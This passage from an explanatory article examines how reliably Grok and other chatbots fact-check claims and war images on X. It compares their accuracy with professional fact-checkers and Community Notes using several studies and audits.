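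ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both identified the picture as a fake, and Gemini cited the fork and spoon, which looked warped and fused together. Microsoft's Copilot gave no verdict, citing insufficient evidence. Dietsch's original was already online, so a checker could have settled the matter by comparing the two.

Loyalty to Musk is a poor explanation for this mistake, since Grok was defending a picture that made him look ridiculous, although de Diesbach had argued after the Gaza errors that Grok's biases align with Musk's ideology. Novak compared the chatbots on one picture, in one conversation each, and any of them might have answered differently on a second attempt.

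## Whether chatbots can be trusted to check facts

### Errors that novices can't spot

Hany Farid, a professor of media forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, uses chatbots in his work. He told NPR, in the June 2025 report published by Michigan Public, that they are good at recognising objects and patterns, such as the cars and building styles typical of a place. But he warned against casually asking one whether a picture is authentic. He said people are "just asking to be lied to" if they don't know when the tool works and can't back it up with older forensic techniques.

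Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, said in the same report that people upload a picture and ask a chatbot to analyse it as a defence analyst would. He said the answers can be impressive and help experts, but won't always help a novice. For example, Grok told some users that the caption on the airport video read "Beirut Airport". An Arabic speaker would have seen at once that this was wrong, but other users had to trust Grok or find another source.

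Grok often gives users little evidence for its answers. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, used a language model to sort Grok's answers to verification requests and found that only 30.4 percent named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that Grok's training data included posts on X, which can be full of misinformation, and that one sentence in a chatbot's instructions can fundamentally change its responses. So people who have learned from experience when to trust Grok may find that xAI has since changed it.

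### Answers within a minute

One argument for Grok is that people often have no quick alternative. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 verification requests that X users posted in January and February 2026. The median reply took 59 seconds. They also checked 29,294 of the posts people had asked about for Community Notes, and only 3.3 percent had a note displayed. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, and only 55 posts had one before anybody asked.

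Grok can also publicly confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes cannot do. Contributors may write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X never displays such notes under the post, however highly people rate them. Contributors wrote 2,981 of these notes on the posts in this sample. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 percent to be true. If it was roughly right, about half of what people doubt on X is accurate.

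This makes errors like the one over Minab more serious. No Community Note could have appeared under the school video to confirm that it was real, so Grok was one of the few places on X where a doubtful user could have checked quickly. Grok told some of those users that the scene was in Pakistan. For the Tehran fire, users got around the rule by attaching notes to Grok's mistaken reply.

There is good evidence that chatbots help with checking written claims. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots, including Grok, 30 questions based on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. Half of the questions were neutral and half were worded as if the story were true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked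 the stories about three-quarters of the time.

The chatbots also did better than search engines. NPR counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, and searches failed more often than chatbots failed to challenge the stories. Caulfield told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such questions right with a search engine "would be ecstatic". He now prefers to start with AI tools when looking for sources outside his own field.

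Caulfield's best example, in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, is a mistake by professional fact-checkers that a chatbot helped him find. PolitiFact had reported that Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, was wrong to say that physics is traditionally the first prize presented at the Nobel ceremony. PolitiFact had confused the order of the announcements with the order of the ceremony. It checked with the Nobel Foundation and updated its article.

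But Caulfield was using a paid model with a 3,500-word prompt he had spent months writing. The free version of Google's AI Mode got the same question wrong. He also calls his tool "a bit iffy on images, like all LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots). His success is consistent with his earlier warning about novices, because he knew how to question the answer and where to find the ceremony's programme.

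### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Thomas Renault and colleagues ran the largest study of Grok's verdicts on X. The September 2026 version of their paper, *Fact-checking using AI*, counts 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot that answers on X, between February and September 2025. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts for the study. Wack and Warren report that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent.

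A February 2026 version of the paper, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), was less favourable to Grok. In its sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64 percent of the time. In the newer version, the gap shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, and more than half of the change came from lower agreement among the professionals. The newer sample of 188 posts is still small. Chance could move Grok's figure by about seven points in either direction, so Grok could be slightly better than the professionals or noticeably worse.

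Grok could have been right more often than its agreement rate of 57.9 percent suggests. Take a hypothetical case in which every verdict is either true or false, and each fact-checker is right 72 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two fact-checkers would agree when both were right (0.72 × 0.72) or both were wrong (0.28 × 0.28), which comes to about 60 percent of the time. A chatbot that was right 68 percent of the time, also independently, would agree with a fact-checker about 58 percent of the time.

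Real verdicts also include intermediate answers such as "mixed". In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts that both had checked, and in only 13.6 percent of cases did they directly conflict, with one rating a post true and the other false. Much of the remaining disagreement was a matter of degree.

Two chatbots can also agree because they make the same mistake. Talbot and Olson (2025), in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, found that Grok and Perplexity both told X users in June 2025 that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly landed in Iran, although no such flight had taken place. A cross-check in Wack and Warren's study therefore gives limited reassurance about Grok's accuracy. They had a Perplexity model check a sample of the posts, and it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones, excluding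 posts it could not resolve.

Similar agreement rates can also hide different kinds of error. Two fact-checkers might disagree about whether an exaggerated statistic is false or merely misleading. Grok might disagree with both because it said a photograph from Gaza was taken in Yemen. Each counts as one disagreement, but Grok's mistake does far more damage.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that fact-checks by chatbots made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, the people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of those who ask Perplexity.

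In an older experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues found that a language model's fact-checks of political headlines could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024). The later study is probably the better guide to Grok because it used newer models and real exchanges from X, but neither experiment was about war footage.

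### Why the average looks better than the war cases

Grok's agreement rate can be reconciled with its record on the airport video because the rate mostly reflects a different task. In Wack and Warren's data, nearly 90 percent of the answered requests were about whether a stated claim was true, and only 5 percent were about whether an image or video was authentic. Chatbots are much better at checking stated claims than at checking whether images and videos are authentic.

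Grok's overall accuracy depends partly on how many requests are about images. In the University of Jaén's World Cup study, it was right about nearly all written claims but only about half of the images and videos. At those rates, it would be right about 94 percent of the time if 5 percent of requests were about images, but 73 percent of the time if half were. This is only an illustration, because the study did not cover everyday questions.

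The 5 percent figure is probably too low for a war. Wack and Warren searched for requests containing "is this true", "is this correct" or "fact-check this", but left out "is this real", which people naturally ask about pictures. Their sample also ended on 28 February 2026, the day the war began.

Alexios Mantzarlis, who runs a public tracker of requests to Grok, strongly advises against relying on Grok for a single verdict about fast-moving news or conflict imagery (*Who gets Grokked the most?*, 2026). He adds that research suggests its assessments may be "more right than wrong at scale". That is useful to someone tracking thousands of posts for signs of misinformation, but much less useful to someone relying on a single answer to check one video.

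### Few readers, and fewer volunteers

Few people see Grok's replies, whether they are right or wrong. When Mei and colleagues checked the replies again after 48 hours, half had 20 views or fewer, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of 39,304. Bobek and colleagues found a similarly low median of 44 views for Grok's replies. A visible Community Note appears under the post itself, where everyone who sees the post can read it. Grok can help the person who asks, but it is a poor way to correct a rumour that has already spread.

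Grok may also be weakening Community Notes, which checks facts better. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's arrival to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports that requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection in the next three months. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial fall in the number of proposed notes, though they say they can't establish from their data that Grok caused it.

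That caution is sensible, because a projection from three months of data can't separate Grok's effect from that of anything else that changed in the spring of 2025, and there is some evidence of volunteer fatigue. About 280,000 people have written at least one note, according to Indicator, but X never publishes roughly 90 percent of their notes. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users asked Grok about a post and whether the post later received a visible note. Grok could still be drawing volunteers away from the programme as a whole, since people who get quick answers from it have less reason to write notes at all.

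If it is, Grok will lose a source that improved its answers about the airport video. But Grok does not always distinguish a published note from a proposed one. In October 2025 MSNBC posted a video of a large protest in Boston, and someone proposed a note wrongly claiming that the footage was from 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that X's system never approved the note, but that screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim. Grok told users that multiple fact-checks had dated the video to 2017, and mentioned the note. That's Nonsense, a British debunking site, points out that there were no such fact-checks. Grok gave the correct year two days later.

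Software is replacing some of the volunteers who write notes on X. In 2025, X began letting people submit AI-written notes. According to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Human raters still decide which notes appear.

### Mistakes by other chatbots

Other chatbots have also misjudged war images. In June 2025 NPR sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude pictures and videos that supposedly showed the war between Israel and Iran. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image was from somewhere else, but then linked it to the wrong military operations. Claude said it couldn't authenticate the material. Its answer was less informative, but the safest of the three for a novice.

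ChatGPT has also mistaken a real photograph for a fake. That month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a picture of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Some users submitted it to ChatGPT, which labeled it fake, and people accused Newsom of sharing a fabrication. Farid's team authenticated the picture. Much the same thing happened to the French lawmaker who posted a genuine photograph from Gaza.

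The cargo plane story misled more chatbots than the two on X. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) tested 11 leading chatbots on false claims from that month's news, and six repeated the story as fact. Talbot and Olson write that The Telegraph and an Australian news site had published it, so a search would have returned respectable sources. NewsGuard disproved the story by checking flight records and asking Flightradar24, the tracking service whose data the posts had cited.

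Over the whole audit, 94 of 330 answers (28 percent) contained false information, and another 38 failed to address the claim. Later audits don't suggest steady improvement. The share of false answers was 20 percent in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and 35 percent in August, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). In January 2026 it was above 28 percent. NewsGuard chooses new claims for each audit, so the jump between July and August was probably due more to the claims than to any change in the chatbots.

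Full Fact's trial compares Grok directly with its rivals. In August 2026 the organisation published a list of 39 major errors from the trial's first five months, of which it found 33 before its articles appeared and six afterwards. Grok was involved in 23 of the 33 errors found before publication, compared with 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten for Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine for ChatGPT and seven for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twenty-seven of the 33 concerned an image or a video.

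On this evidence, chatbots in general are unreliable fact-checkers, and Grok is worse than the others. The comparison is rough, because Full Fact does not say how many questions it put to each model. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online for Gemini to find.

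None of these audits adequately tests whether chatbots can recognize true claims. NPR and NewsGuard asked only about false stories, and Full Fact asked mostly about claims it was debunking. A chatbot that answered "false" to every question would get a nearly perfect score, yet it would also reject every real recording from a war. A fair test would also include genuine footage, mixed with the fakes in unpredictable proportions.

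### What improves the answers

Better evidence improves a chatbot's fact-checking far more than more time for reasoning does. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models had to choose among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored them with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one.

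Without outside sources, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Step-by-step reasoning added only 0.06 on average, according to a summary by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. Web search helped OpenAI's models somewhat, but Google's models often failed to find useful pages. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the most relevant ones along with the claim. This raised scores by 233 percent on average, and the best reached 0.90.

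PolitiFact had already checked the claims used in the experiment, so it shows only that models can find and apply an existing verdict. That ability would have helped with the airport video once fact-checkers had traced it to Instagram, but it would have done little for people who asked in the first hours. Full Fact saw the same benefit on a small scale when every chatbot that had accepted a fake picture from a Ryanair flight corrected itself after the fact-check appeared.

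Caulfield recommends that users ask a chatbot to take a "second whack" at the question by rechecking the evidence and sources, and told NPR that the second answer is usually better. This doesn't always work with images. When a journalist asked Grok again about the fake picture of Elon Musk at the White House dinner, it only became more certain.

Another approach is to have people judge the AI's work before the public sees it. Li and Bakker, in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a system that searched the web and X, drafted Community Notes and checked the links. Over three months it wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all found the AI's notes helpful more often than the human ones, by about ten percentage points among centrists.

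X's scoring showed no significant difference between the AI's notes and the human ones, but the AI's notes had arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes scored 0.21 and the human ones 0.18. These scores measure how helpful raters found the notes, which is not the same as accuracy. However, a note needs support from people who usually disagree to score well, which makes it harder for a partisan falsehood to do so.

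This arrangement loses most of Grok's speed advantage, because users have to flag a post before an AI writer may draft a note, and the note then needs ratings. The AI's lead over human writers was also smallest on posts about AI-generated content.
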